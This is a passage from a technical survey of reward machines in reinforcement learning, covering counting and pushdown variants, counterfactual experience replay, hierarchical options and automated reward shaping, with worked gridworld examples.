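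How much a hierarchy saves depends on how often its machines are reused. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues give the rule of thumb that a hierarchy is worthwhile when the machines at one level make more calls than there are machines at the level below. If every machine has only two states and one edge, a hierarchy of height h has 2h states, while the equivalent flat machine has only two. Collecting n different items has no obvious repetition for a hierarchy to exploit.

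To test whether the hierarchy also helps a learner, they wrote hierarchies by hand for three CraftWorld tasks and compared them with the smallest equivalent flat machines. The maps were 13 × 13 grids with four rooms, and each room had a lava cell that the agent had to avoid. They averaged the results over five runs, each with a different set of ten random maps. On the simplest task, with height 2, the agent learned about equally fast with either description. On the tasks with heights 3 and 4, learning converged faster with the hierarchy than with the flat machine, whether the flat machine was used with the same learning method or with counterfactual replay. The benefit was smaller on maps without lava, on small maps and in the water world, where the agent reaches its goals easily.

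A smaller description also makes a machine easier to infer from experience. For the height-2 task, the program that learns hierarchies took 1.5 seconds on average, while four methods for learning flat machines took between 3.2 and 347.5 seconds. For harder tasks, it needed at most a few minutes, but none of the four methods learned an informative flat machine within the two-hour limit. Part of the difference comes from how the methods write edges. With six colours of ball, 32 possible labels contain red and 32 contain green. For the task "red, then green", a method that writes one edge per label may need 64 edges, while one that puts formulas on its edges needs two.

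### Numeric reward machines

A machine can also store numbers in variables. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (2025) defines numeric reward machines, whose variables are discrete and bounded. In its example of delivering boxes, the machine has only two states before completion, however many boxes there are. This keeps the description short but gives the learner no intermediate stages to aim for. The paper therefore unfolds the machine into an ordinary one, which provides those stages but has a copy of each state for each combination of values. A variable that counts the remaining boxes from n down to 0 creates up to n + 1 copies of each state, and n yes/no variables recording which boxes have arrived create up to 2ⁿ.

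An earlier version, *Numeric Reward Machines* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2024), leaves the number of states unchanged and uses the distance d to the next target to give more frequent rewards. Its numeric machine gives a reward of −d at every step. Its numeric–Boolean machine gives a small reward r for each step that reduces the distance and a larger reward R for reaching the target.

The frequent rewards can change which policy is best. With the numeric–Boolean machine, an agent can step away from the target and back again to earn another r. This detour delays R by two steps, which lowers its discounted value by R(1 − γ²), and adds an r one step later, worth γr. With one target, the detour lowers the total return only if r < R(1 − γ²)/γ, or about 0.21 when R = 1 and γ = 0.9. If there are two targets and every move brings the agent closer to one of them, the limit falls to R(1 − γ), or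 0.1.

Levina and colleagues tested the machines on a 41 × 41 grid without obstacles. The agent had to visit an object of type a, or a then b, or a then b then c. They generated ten random maps with one object of each type and ten with two of each, and ran each algorithm six times per map. Learners with either of the new machines converged faster than learners with the original machine and reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards without changing the best policy.

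With the numeric machine, the agent found the shortest path only when there was a single type of object to visit. For longer sequences, Levina and colleagues had to raise the final reward from 0 to 10,000 or 100,000, and they leave explaining why to future work. A likely reason is that reaching *a* switches the penalty to the distance from *b*, which may be much larger. With γ = 0.9, pacing next to *a* forever gives a total discounted penalty of about 15, while walking 20 cells to *b* gives more than 110. Unless the final reward is large, the agent does better by never reaching *a*.

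### Counting reward automata

*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds a fixed number of counters to a reward machine. Each counter holds a non-negative integer. A transition depends on the current state, the label and whether each counter is zero, and it adds a fixed, possibly negative amount to each counter. The automaton can also make a transition without reading a label. A reward machine is the special case in which the counters never change.

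In one example, an agent moves on a grid with letters on some cells. It visits A repeatedly until, after N visits, the letter changes to B. It must then visit B once and C exactly N times. An automaton with a counter can track this task for every N using two non-terminal states. It adds one to the counter at every A and, after B, subtracts one at every C. No finite reward machine can track the task for every N. With two counters, an automaton can simulate any computer program, so it can express any reward rule that a program can compute.

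Counters make the product MDP larger because its states include the counter values. If an episode lasts at most H steps and no transition adds more than m to a counter, no counter can exceed mH. Two counters that go up by at most one per step therefore have up to 101² = 10,201 combinations of values in a 100-step episode, and the learner may need a separate set of Q-values for each.

Bester and colleagues first tested a variant of the letter task in which the agent visits A N times, then B, then C, then D N times. Over 40 trials, their automaton needed fewer environment steps than ordinary reward machines with counterfactual replay, with or without reward shaping. But the comparison favours the automaton, because one automaton covered every N, while they trained a new policy with a separate reward machine for each N. A single reward machine could also cover every N up to a limit M, using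 about 3M states, and comparing the automaton with that machine would have tested more directly what the counters add.

In their second experiment, Bester and colleagues compared machine sizes in the office gridworld, where the agent collects a random number of letters, makes one coffee for each, and delivers everything without breaking a decoration. The automaton has three non-terminal states and two counters, whatever the maximum number of letters. The equivalent reward machine grows with that maximum, because it needs a state for each combination of task stage and counter values. They had to write a program to generate these machines, which they found hard to check. Over five trials, the agent also learned faster with the automaton. A third task, delivering exactly one letter, needed no counter, and the two approaches performed about equally well over ten trials.

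### Pushdown reward machines

Counters are a poor way to store a sequence. In the main example of *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, the agent searches a maze for treasure and must return to the start by retracing its exact path. After n moves, there are up to 4ⁿ paths to distinguish. A pushdown reward machine stores the path on a stack. Each transition reads the current state, the label and the top symbol of the stack, then replaces that symbol with a possibly empty string. The maze machine pushes each move onto the stack on the way out. On the way back, it pops one move per step and penalizes the agent for any move that is not the reverse of the popped one. For a maze of any size, the machine has four states, including the end states for success and failure.

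This machine's expressive power lies between that of one-counter and two-counter automata. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* shows how to convert a one-counter automaton into such a machine by storing one stack symbol for each unit of the counter, with a marker at the bottom to indicate zero. Because a transition can remove only one symbol, subtracting more than one requires extra states. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) instead bases its reward machines on a specification language with built-in memory, which can express counting and conditions with parameters.

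A policy that takes the whole stack as input can be enormous. If each of 20 moves adds one of four symbols, there are about 1.5 trillion possible stacks. The paper therefore also considers policies that use only the top k symbols. With k = 1, the policy has to cover only five cases (four symbols and the empty stack), however long the episode is. This is enough for an optimal policy in the maze, because the top symbol determines the only correct move on the way back.

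The agent sometimes needs to see more of the stack. If the stack lists rooms to clean, and each needs different supplies, the agent saves trips by looking at the whole list before it leaves the storeroom. The paper gives a test for whether the top k symbols are enough. The designer limits the stack to the height it can reach in one episode, solves the product MDP, and checks whether situations that differ only below the top k symbols always have the same value and best actions. The test requires the transition probabilities and a solution to the larger problem, so it is little help to an agent that has yet to learn either. In a small experiment, the stack held one to five paint stains and the agent had to request the right amount of soap. Of five agents that could see between one and five symbols, those that saw more learned better policies, and only the one that saw all five learned an optimal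 policy.

In the maze, an automaton with counters has no such shortcut and has to encode the whole path as a number. The paper proves that for a similar task, recognising a sequence followed by its mirror image, such an automaton needs exponentially many configurations, however many counters it has. A policy that sees the whole stack is no smaller in the worst case. The stack helps because it keeps the symbol the agent needs next on top.

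### Replay when there are too many configurations

Counterfactual experience replay uses each real step to update the learner's estimates for every machine state. With counters or a stack, it would have to update them for every configuration, and there may be infinitely many if episode length is unlimited. Bester and colleagues make the set finite by using the upper limit on the counters. After each step, their algorithm updates the estimates for every machine state with every combination of counter values up to that limit, and it has the same convergence guarantee as Q-learning. For the office automaton, which has three states, two counters and a limit of 100, it makes about 30,000 updates per step. They suggest recording the counter values that have occurred and replaying only those.

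The version for pushdown machines keeps a list of every stack seen so far in training and combines each one with every machine state. It skips stacks that never occur, and the first updates take little computation because the list is short. However, the list can keep growing as the agent explores.

In *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, agents with replay learned fastest on a version of the letter task. Replay let the agent that saw the whole stack succeed where plain Q-learning failed. Agents with replay also did best on a 20 × 20 grid where they had to make eight deliveries in a given order. Agents trained with replay on four deliveries completed eight in testing.

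In the treasure maze, almost every new path adds new stacks to the list. The researchers tested agents in mazes of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 cells with limited computing time. Agents with replay solved only the smallest maze, because the updates used up the time in the other two, except for the counter automaton with replay, which solved none. The only agent to solve all three used plain Q-learning and saw just the top symbol of the stack. In this task, giving the policy less to distinguish helped more than making more updates per step.

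Training with replay also failed to finish in a continuous water world, where it exceeded the server's time limit. The agent had to touch eight numbered balls and then, for each one in reverse order, touch one of two other balls depending on whether the number was odd or even. Without replay, an agent that saw the machine state and the top of the stack learned the task on both maps. On the larger map, it succeeded consistently from the 20th training episode, while a recurrent neural network, which had to learn what to remember, never solved the task.

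## How does counterfactual experience replay turn one step into many?

Counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM) is a method for learning from each real step as if the machine had been in every one of its states. Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed CRM as a simpler form of QRM, their 2018 method.

### The algorithm

Each step of CRM goes as follows:

1. In environment state s and machine state u, the agent chooses an action a, usually the one with the highest estimate q(s, u, a).
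2. The agent takes the action and observes the next state s′.
3. The labelling function computes the label L(s, a, s′).
4. For every machine state ū in U, the algorithm computes the next machine state ū′ = δᵤ(ū, L(s, a, s′)) and the reward r̄ that the machine gives for this transition at ū.
5. An off-policy learner receives all |U| experiences (s, ū, a, r̄, s′, ū′).
6. The agent continues from s′ and from the real next machine state.

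With tabular Q-learning, step 5 consists of the update

q(s, ū, a) ← q(s, ū, a) + α · [ r̄ + γ · max q(s′, ū′, a′) − q(s, ū, a) ] for every ū in U,

where the maximum runs over next actions a′. If s′ ends the episode or ū′ is a terminal state, the target is just r̄. One of the |U| experiences is the real one, with ū = u, and the rest are copies that differ only in their machine states and rewards. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that CRM adds only two lines of code to Q-learning on the product MDP.

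A copy can end the task when the real step does not, and vice versa. For example, when the agent delivers the coffee, the real episode ends, but the copy for "no coffee yet" stays in that state, so its target still includes the value of continuing from the office.

### A walk into the office without coffee

On the four-cell map from earlier (office, corridor, coffee station, decoration), the agent starts in the corridor without coffee and walks left into the office. With α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and all estimates at 0, CRM makes two updates:

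| Machine state ū | Next machine state | Reward | Target | New estimate for going left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀, no coffee (real) | u₀ | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0 |
| u₁, carrying coffee (copy) | "delivered" | 1 | 1 | 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5 |

The agent learns nothing about delivery from the real update, but the copy raises the value of going left with coffee to 0.5, even though the agent has never had coffee. If the agent keeps entering the office, this estimate is 1 − 0.5ⁿ after n entrances, or about 0.97 after five, so the agent has learned the last move of the task before it finds the coffee station.

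Suppose the agent now completes the same five-step trajectory as the structure-blind learner did. At step 4, going left from (coffee station, u₁) leads to a pair already worth 0.5, so that move's value rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. Step 5 then raises the value of the delivery move from 0.5 to 0.75. In the second episode, going right from (corridor, u₀) to fetch the coffee gets its first positive value, about 0.1, which took the structure-blind learner three episodes on the same trajectory.

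### When the copies are valid

The copy for u₁ is valid experience because the agent moves through the building the same way with or without coffee, so p(s′ | s, a) does not depend on u. If carrying coffee made the agent slip more often, a step taken without coffee would be sampled from the wrong transition probabilities for u₁.

A designer could fix this by recording in the environment state whether the agent has a cup in its hand. The copy for u₁ would then combine "no cup in hand" with "carrying coffee", a pair that never occurs. Updating its value in a table is harmless but wasted work. CRM therefore helps most when the environment state contains little information about the agent's progress through the task.

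Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, adapt counterfactual experience replay to problems in which the history changes the dynamics instead of the reward. In one task, an agent on a 5 × 5 grid treats a patient. At first, the patient's symptoms get worse with probability 0.75 at each step. Once the agent has visited gene sites 1, 2, 1 and 4 in that order, the symptoms improve with probability 0.75. A five-state automaton tracks the visits, with four states before the change and one after it. A step taken before the change is a valid sample for all four earlier states but not for the last one.

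Corazza and colleagues therefore update only the automaton states that share the current state's dynamics. In their other task, involving traffic lights, six of the seven states share the same dynamics. Over the first 100,000 steps, their algorithm updated an average of 5.6 states per step in the traffic task and 1.9 in the medical task, and replay improved early learning more in the traffic task. Their agent has to infer the automaton as it learns, so replay can use a misleading sample to update several states at once while the agent's guess about the current dynamics is wrong.

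They also note that the current automaton state alone determines which states to update, so the choice does not depend on the outcome. Choosing copies by their outcomes would bias the estimates. Suppose a move made with coffee ends in the office four times out of five, for a reward of 1, and otherwise on a decoration, for a reward of 0. The move is worth 0.8, but a program that kept only the rewarded copies would estimate its value at 1.

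CRM also requires a machine that the algorithm can evaluate from any state. Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026) observe in *Do It for HER* that this is always possible because the agent simulates the automaton, though it cannot simulate the environment. For example, the algorithm can compute δᵤ(u₁, {o}) while the real machine is in u₀, but it cannot find out where the agent would have gone from another cell.

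Finally, the learner has to be off-policy, because the agent chose its action for the real machine state. When an agent without coffee goes right from the corridor, the copy for u₁ shows an agent with coffee walking away from the office. Q-learning can use this copy because it only estimates the value of going right in u₁, assuming the best actions afterwards. An on-policy method estimates how well the agent's current policy performs, so the detour would lower its estimate even if that policy would have gone left with coffee.

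### Why Q-learning still converges

Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that CRM with tabular Q-learning converges to an optimal policy, provided the agent visits every state–action pair infinitely often. They reuse Watkins and Dayan's 1992 proof for ordinary Q-learning, adding only the fact that each copy has the right probability.

To see why it does, take any machine state ū. When the agent takes action a in s, the environment draws s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the machine's rules then determine ū′. The pair (s′, ū′) therefore comes up exactly as often as it would if the agent had taken a in (s, ū) in the product MDP. Given the current estimates, the average target of the copy is

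Σ p(s′ | s, a) · [ r̄ + γ · max q(s′, ū′, a′) ],

where the sum runs over next states s′. This is the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation for (s, ū) and a, with the estimates in place of the true values. Each copy thus moves its estimate in the right direction on average, just as a real visit would. The supplement to the 2018 paper makes the same argument for QRM, whose every update is a Q-learning update on the product MDP.

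The copies also make it easier to meet the requirement of infinitely many visits. A structure-blind learner has to try every action infinitely often in every pair (s, u). With CRM, trying an action once in s updates its estimates for all machine states, so the agent only has to try every action infinitely often in every environment state. The estimates for "carrying coffee" keep improving even when the agent goes a long time without finding the coffee station.

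The learning rate has to account for the copies. Corazza and colleagues reduce the rate of each table entry as it receives more updates, including those from copies. The νth update of an entry has the rate τ/(τ + ν − 1), where τ is 100 in the medical task and 50 in the traffic task. An entry's first update therefore replaces its old value completely, and later updates change it less and less.

None of this guarantees convergence when a neural network replaces the table. Deep Q-networks (DQN), the standard version of Q-learning with a neural network, have no such guarantee even without counterfactual copies of each experience.

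### Many updates from one outcome

The |U| copies are not |U| independent samples, because they all contain the same s′. If the agent slips, it slips in every copy.

Suppose the agent tries a move ten times, with a 0.8 probability of success each time, and the machine has 26 states, as in the task with three errands. CRM makes 260 updates, but they all depend on the same ten outcomes. The success rate over ten tries has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10), or about 0.13. With 260 independent tries, it would be about 0.025. Averaging over the machine states does not reduce the error, because extra failures among the ten tries lower all 26 estimates together.

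The convergence proof doesn't require independence between table entries. Each copy updates a different entry, so each entry gets at most one new sample per real step. CRM's advantage is that it updates all 26 entries at each step, while a structure-blind learner updates only one.

If an agent could start from any pair (s, u), a structure-blind learner would need |U| times as many steps as CRM to try every action equally often in every pair. Real agents reach later machine states only by completing earlier stages, which may rarely happen early in training. The structure-blind learner then gets very few samples for those states, so CRM can save more than a factor of |U|.

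### QRM and neural networks

QRM learns a separate value function q_u for each machine state u. After a real step from s to s′, it updates all of them:

q_u(s, a) ← q_u(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max q_u′(s′, a′) − q_u(s, a) ],

where u′ and r are the next machine state and the reward that the machine gives from u. The target uses the value function of the next machine state, which connects the stages of the task. If the copy for "no coffee yet" reaches the coffee station, its target comes from the value function for "carrying coffee".

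In tables, QRM and CRM are the same algorithm, because QRM only splits CRM's table by machine state and makes identical updates to it.

The 2018 paper applies QRM to several tasks at once. In its example, the agent has three tasks in an office building: delivering coffee, patrolling A to D, and delivering both coffee and mail. The paper counts end states, so the machines have four, four and five states, and QRM learns 13 value functions. When an agent on patrol happens to enter the office, it learns nothing useful for the patrol, but the same step updates the value functions for both deliveries. The step can be reused across tasks because all three take place in the same building.

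With neural networks, QRM trains one network per machine state, while CRM trains a single network that takes both s and u as input. What CRM's network learns for one machine state can carry over to another, which can help or hurt learning. CRM is also easier to implement. DQN stores experiences in a replay buffer and trains on random batches from it, so CRM can add its copies to the buffer. The same works for deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a method for continuous actions such as the forces on a robot's joints. Toro Icarte and colleagues found it unclear how to combine QRM with DDPG.

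However, a single network may need to be larger. In the water world, CRM matched QRM with three hidden layers of 1,024 units, while each of QRM's networks had six hidden layers of 64. CRM's network has about 2.1 million weights between hidden layers, about 102 times as many as each of QRM's networks.

In these experiments, CRM's replay buffer held 50,000 × |U| experiences and each of its batches contained 32 × |U|, where |U| is the number of machine states. The structure-blind learner used 50,000 and 32. Both buffers therefore covered the same number of real steps, and each CRM batch contained an average of 32 experiences per machine state. With a buffer of the ordinary size, the counterfactual experiences would have made CRM discard older real steps |U| times as fast.

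### Earlier methods and hindsight experience replay

QRM grew out of LPOPL, an algorithm for tasks written in linear temporal logic (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018, *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL*). LPOPL uses progression, which rewrites a formula after each step so that it describes only what remains to be done. For example, "eventually get coffee, and then eventually reach the office" becomes "eventually reach the office" once the agent has coffee. Each remaining formula is a subtask with its own policy, and LPOPL trains them all in parallel from the same off-policy experience. QRM generalises this by replacing the formulas with machine states, which can also give different rewards for different behaviours.

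CRM also resembles hindsight experience replay (HER), which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017 for tasks with a goal, such as reaching a given position. If an agent sets out for one place and ends up in another, HER stores the failed attempt along with a copy whose goal is the place the agent reached. The copy counts as a success, so it gives the learner a reward.

HER and CRM both relabel real experience. HER changes the goal, while CRM keeps the task and changes the record of how much of it the agent has done. HER needs a set of possible goals and a test of whether a state achieves a given goal, but its policy can generalise to goals that were not in its training. Toro Icarte and colleagues did not know how to make a CRM policy generalise to new reward machines. However, CRM can handle tasks that a goal state cannot describe, such as touching balls in a strict order without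 touching any others, or running back and forth between two points.

Another difference is that CRM makes the same |U| copies whatever happens, while HER picks its new goal after seeing where the agent ended up. In a random environment, HER can therefore make an action look better than it is, because it counts a lucky arrival as a success for that place but may assign other goals to the failed attempts to get there.

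Olivieri and colleagues combine CRM with HER for continuous control, in tasks such as driving a car to one point in a parking area and then another. Each goal is a pair of an environment state and an automaton state. CRM first copies each real experience once for every automaton state. HER then adds a second version of each copy, replacing its goal with the last pair reached in its trajectory. This produces about 2|U| artificial experiences per real one. On their hardest parking task, only the combination learned a successful policy. CRM alone helped little when the goal was hard to discover.

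### When the copies carry no news

CRM helps when the agent accidentally makes a move that would have been useful at another stage of the task. This happens easily in the office task because the agent can reach the office without coffee. However, CRM can't create a reward from a transition the agent has never made.

Now suppose the four cells are in the order start, corridor, coffee station, office. The agent must pass the coffee station to reach the office, so it always arrives with coffee. Until the first delivery, every copy earns 0 and every estimate stays at 0, as it does for the structure-blind learner.

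CRM doesn't help after the first delivery either, if the agent walks straight to the office each time. The reward's effect still moves back only one pair per episode, as it does for the structure-blind learner. The extra updates apply to pairs off the direct route, such as being at the start with coffee already in hand.

Toro Icarte and colleagues designed a harder version of this situation for a simulated running robot. The robot has to pass points B, C, D and E in order, then reach F to earn 1,000. The machine is a chain of six states, and no copy can earn the final reward until the robot reaches F. CRM helped a little in some runs, but not reliably. It did much better on another task, in which the robot runs back and forth between A and B. If the robot reaches A when it should be heading for B, CRM can still learn from the mistake through the copy for "heading for A".

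CRM does not direct exploration towards the next subgoal either. On the original four-cell map, the agent may know how to deliver coffee before it has found any, but it chooses its actions from the estimates for u₀. Those stay at 0 until the agent has reached the coffee station, so it searches for coffee no faster than it would without CRM.

### The computing cost

CRM makes |U| updates per environment step where the structure-blind learner makes one. Let e be the computing time for a step in the environment, including the labelling function, and let c be the time to evaluate the machine once and make one update. Over T steps, the totals are

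structure-blind learner: T · (e + c)

CRM: T · (e + |U| · c).

In a table, c grows with the number of actions, because each update compares the values of all the next actions. With 26 machine states and four actions, CRM looks up 104 next-step values after every step. When the agent learns several tasks at once, |U| is the total number of states in all their machines.

How much this matters depends on e. If e equals c, CRM with 26 machine states takes 27/2 = 13.5 times as long per step as the structure-blind learner. On a robot that takes a second per step, a few dozen table updates make almost no difference. The updates can also run in parallel, which reduces the waiting time but not the computation.

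For machines with too many states to update every value function at each step, the 2018 paper suggests updating only a random subset. With k updates per step, the total falls to T · (e + k · c). The convergence argument still applies as long as the choice of subset does not depend on the outcome and every entry keeps getting updates.

Timed reward machines, whose transitions can depend on clocks, require more selective copying. A single clock that runs from 0 to 100 multiplies the number of copies by 101, and the agent's choice of how long to wait before acting multiplies it again. *About Time* (2025) therefore generates copies only for clock values near the real one, typically less than five units away, and for delays that would let the machine make a transition.

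## How do hierarchical decomposition and reward shaping use the machine's graph?

Toro Icarte and colleagues propose two methods that use the machine's graph to steer the agent towards the next stage of its task, which CRM doesn't do. Hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM) turns the graph's edges into separate subproblems, because the edges show which events advance the task. Automated reward shaping uses the machine's rewards to work out how much each stage is worth, then turns those values into extra rewards.

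### One option for each edge

HRM relies on options, which Sutton, Precup and Singh introduced in 1999. An option is a sub-policy that runs until a stated condition ends it. HRM creates one for every edge of the machine. The option for the edge from u to a target state uₜ works as follows:

- The agent can start it in any environment state, as long as the machine is in u.
- Its policy chooses actions from the environment state alone, because the machine stays in u while the option runs.
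- It ends as soon as the machine leaves u, whether for uₜ or for another state, or when the environment reaches a terminal state.

Suppose the agent has to bring both coffee and mail to the office. The machine has four non-terminal states: u₀ (nothing yet), u₁ (coffee only), u₂ (mail only) and u₃ (both). Five edges join different states: two for fetching coffee (u₀ to u₁ and u₂ to u₃), two for fetching the mail (u₀ to u₂ and u₁ to u₃), and one for delivering both (u₃ to the terminal state). Each non-terminal state also has a self-loop for steps that change nothing, so there are nine options.

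A self-loop option is useful only if the agent can gain by staying at one stage. Toro Icarte and colleagues leave these options out of their experiments because no optimal policy needs them there. They also leave out options that lead to bad terminal states. If the agent must avoid decorations, each of the four states gains an edge to "broken", which brings the total to 13 options, but pruning still leaves the five useful ones.

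Each option has its own reward. For a transition from s to s′, it is the machine's reward at u plus

- r⁺, a bonus, if the machine moves from u to uₜ;
- r⁻, a penalty, if the machine moves from u to any other state;
- nothing if the machine stays in u.

Self-loop options get neither the bonus nor the penalty. In the gridworld experiments, the bonus r⁺ was 1 and the penalty r⁻ was 0. Even with no penalty, reaching the wrong state ends the option without a bonus. So if the mail lies on the way to the coffee station, the option for getting coffee before the mail learns to walk around the mail.

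A high-level policy chooses which edge to follow whenever an option ends. It learns a value q(s, u, uₜ) for each edge that leaves the current machine state. If an option runs for k steps, earns r₁, …, r_k from the machine and ends in (s′, u′), the target for its value is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(k−1)·r_k + γ^k · max q(s′, u′, uₜ′),

where the maximum runs over the edges that leave u′. The last term disappears if the episode is over. The high-level policy uses only the machine's own rewards, without the bonuses. After pruning, it has a real choice only in u₀, where it can send the agent for coffee or mail first, depending on where the agent is.

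This choice takes account of the rest of the route. *The Logical Options Framework* (Araki, Li and colleagues, 2021) illustrates why that matters with a parent who must either collect a child or buy groceries, and then go home. A greedy planner collects the child because that is the shorter first step, but the whole trip is longer than it would be if the parent bought groceries instead.

Araki and colleagues' framework uses one option for each subgoal instead of one for each edge. The coffee-and-mail task then needs only three options, for coffee, mail and office. Collecting ten items in any order needs only ten, although the machine has 5,120 edges between different states. These options do not depend on the machine, so they can also be reused. Recombining them for a new task took only 10 to 50 planning iterations and no further environment steps.

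### Why the options are quick to learn

HRM trains all its options at once, using counterfactual copies of each real step. For every edge from ū to ūₜ, the algorithm works out where the machine would have gone from ū and moves the option's estimate for (s, a) towards

option reward + γ · max q(s′, a′),

where q is the same option's value function. If the machine would have left ū, the target is just the option reward. In CRM, by contrast, the target at an edge includes the value of the next machine state, so it depends on how well the agent has learned the rest of the task.

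Suppose the agent makes the same five moves on the four-cell map as before, with all estimates starting at 0, α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The first move takes it into the office without coffee. The delivery option's estimate for going left from the corridor rises to 1, because the copy for u₁ receives the machine's reward of 1 and a bonus of 1. The third move reaches the coffee station, and the fetching option's estimate for going right from the corridor rises to 0.5. The move that fetches the coffee therefore gets a positive value in the first episode, whereas this takes until the second episode with CRM and the third with the structure-blind learner.

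HRM has a larger advantage when CRM's copies carry no reward. If the office lies behind the coffee station, CRM learns nothing until the first delivery, but HRM's fetching option gets its bonus the first time the agent reaches the coffee. Similarly, the simulated robot that must pass B, C, D and E before reaching F gets a bonus at every point instead of a single reward at the end.

The high-level policy also makes only two decisions in a delivery that takes 20 moves, so the final reward has to pass back through two estimates instead of 20.

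### The nearest coffee station

HRM can settle on a worse policy because each option ignores what comes after its edge. Suppose an office has two coffee stations and γ is 0.9:

| | Near station | Far station |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to the coffee | 3 | 5 |
| Steps from there to the office | 9 | 3 |
| Total steps | 12 | 8 |
| Discounted bonus for the fetching option | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Discounted reward for the whole task | 0.31 | 0.48 |

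The fetching option learns to go to the near station, where it gets the same bonus two steps sooner. The whole trip then takes 12 steps instead of 8. The high-level policy can't correct this because both stations belong to the same edge, so no option leads specifically to the far one. More training only makes the agent better at reaching the near station. Toro Icarte and colleagues call the options myopic and show the same problem on their office map.

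In *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options*, Saha, Deb and colleagues (2026) prove a weaker guarantee for options built from machine edges. In never-ending tasks, where the agent maximises its average reward per step, their algorithms converge to a hierarchically optimal policy, the best policy that only chooses between the given options. They add that optimality among all policies requires each option to be optimal for its own subtask. This condition is not sufficient, since the option that goes to the near coffee station already meets it.

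One remedy is to value each station separately. *Planning with a Learned Policy Basis to Optimally Solve Complex Tasks* (Kuric, Infante and colleagues, 2024) does this for an office with two coffee machines, two mail points and two delivery offices. The method treats these six stations as exits and learns a set of policies that includes an optimal one for any values the exits might have. For each policy, it also learns the probability of ending at each exit, discounted by the time taken. Given a new task, a planner computes the value of reaching each exit from each reward-machine state. Collecting coffee and mail in any order takes four states, so the planner computes 4 × 6 = 24 values.

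In the example with two stations, being at the near station with coffee is worth 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43, and being at the far one is worth 0.9² = 0.81. Discounting these values by the three steps to the near station and the five steps to the far one gives 0.31 and 0.48, so the planner chooses the far station. Kuric and colleagues prove that their method finds a globally optimal policy, even in random environments, if the policies in the set are optimal. However, the method must learn a larger set of policies before planning can begin.

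Another remedy is to replace the fixed bonus with the value of the state where the option ends. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) allows such exit rewards in its general framework. The fetching option would then get 0.43 at the near station and 0.81 at the far one, so it would learn to go to the far one. But these values are uninformative until the agent has learned something about delivery, so the option would lose part of the early signal that makes HRM fast.

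HRM can also lose reward because it commits the agent to an option until the machine changes state. An agent that sets out for coffee and slips towards the mail cannot switch, even if the mail is now the better first errand. In a gridworld example by Liu and Jing, where each step gives a reward of −1, an agent that always finishes its current subtask needs 12 steps on average. Letting it choose again at every step, with the same policy, reduces this to 11, and optimising the high-level policy for choosing at every step reduces it to 8. Liu and Jing also prove that in a two-level hierarchy such as HRM's, choosing again at every step never lowers the return of a high-level policy that was optimal with commitment.

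### When the decomposition loses nothing

If there is only one coffee station, and the environment state is just the agent's location, the delivery always starts from the same state, so the fastest way to the coffee is also the best start to the whole task. Araki and colleagues prove more generally that their composed policy is optimal if each subgoal corresponds to a single environment state, every step has a finite cost, and the episode ends only when the task is complete.

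The condition is hard to meet in continuous environments. Araki and colleagues tested robot arms whose subgoals were spherical regions, so the arm could enter a region in many positions and at many speeds. QRM learned more slowly than their options but eventually earned more reward. Araki and colleagues suggest this is because a policy trained on the whole task can swing the arm through one target on its way to the next.

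The decomposition may still lose almost nothing if finishing one subtask quickly also prepares the agent for the next. The simulated running robot should pass B at full speed if its next target is C, further along the track. But if it has to run back and forth between A and B, arriving at full speed makes it overshoot. Toro Icarte and colleagues found that CRM learned to slow down before the turn in the back-and-forth task, while HRM did not.

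A machine that requires events in an unnecessary order can also make every method learn a longer route than the task needs. If it requires coffee before mail, even CRM converges only to the best policy that fetches coffee first. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (2024) addresses this with machines that allow more ways of completing a task. It proves that their optimal policies are at least as good as those from a machine based on any single partial-order plan, which fixes the order of only some of its steps.

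### Turning the machine into extra rewards

Badly chosen shaping rewards can change which policy is best. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a football-playing agent that earns a reward for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this problem. Their method assigns a number Φ, the potential, to every state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at each step. Over an episode of T steps, the potentials of all the states in between cancel, and the discounted sum of the extra rewards is

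γ^T · Φ(last state) − Φ(first state).

If terminal states have potential 0, only −Φ(first state) remains. The agent receives this amount whatever it does, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. The same holds for episodes that never end if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The bonus that Levina and colleagues tested for approaching a target does not have this form, so it could reward detours.

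Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the potentials automatically by treating the machine as a small MDP. Its states are the machine states and its actions are the labels, as if the agent could make any event happen in a single step. The value of each machine state satisfies

v(u) = max [ δᵣ(u, σ) + γ · v(δᵤ(u, σ)) ],

where the maximum runs over labels σ and terminal states have value 0. The algorithm starts with all values at 0 and applies this equation until nothing changes, which requires no environment steps. For the coffee task with γ = 0.9, an agent carrying coffee could earn 1 immediately, so v(u₁) = 1. Without coffee it is one event further away, so v(u₀) = 0.9.

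The potential is then Φ(s, u) = −v(u), or −0.9 before the coffee and −1 after it. The table shows the resulting rewards, along with those for the opposite sign:

| Machine transition | Original reward | Shaped, Φ = −v | Shaped, Φ = v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in u₀ (no coffee) | 0 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| u₀ to u₁ (fetch coffee) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in u₁ (carrying coffee) | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| u₁ to "delivered" | 1 | 2 | 0 |
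| u₀ to "broken" | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| u₁ to "broken" | 0 | 1 | −1 |

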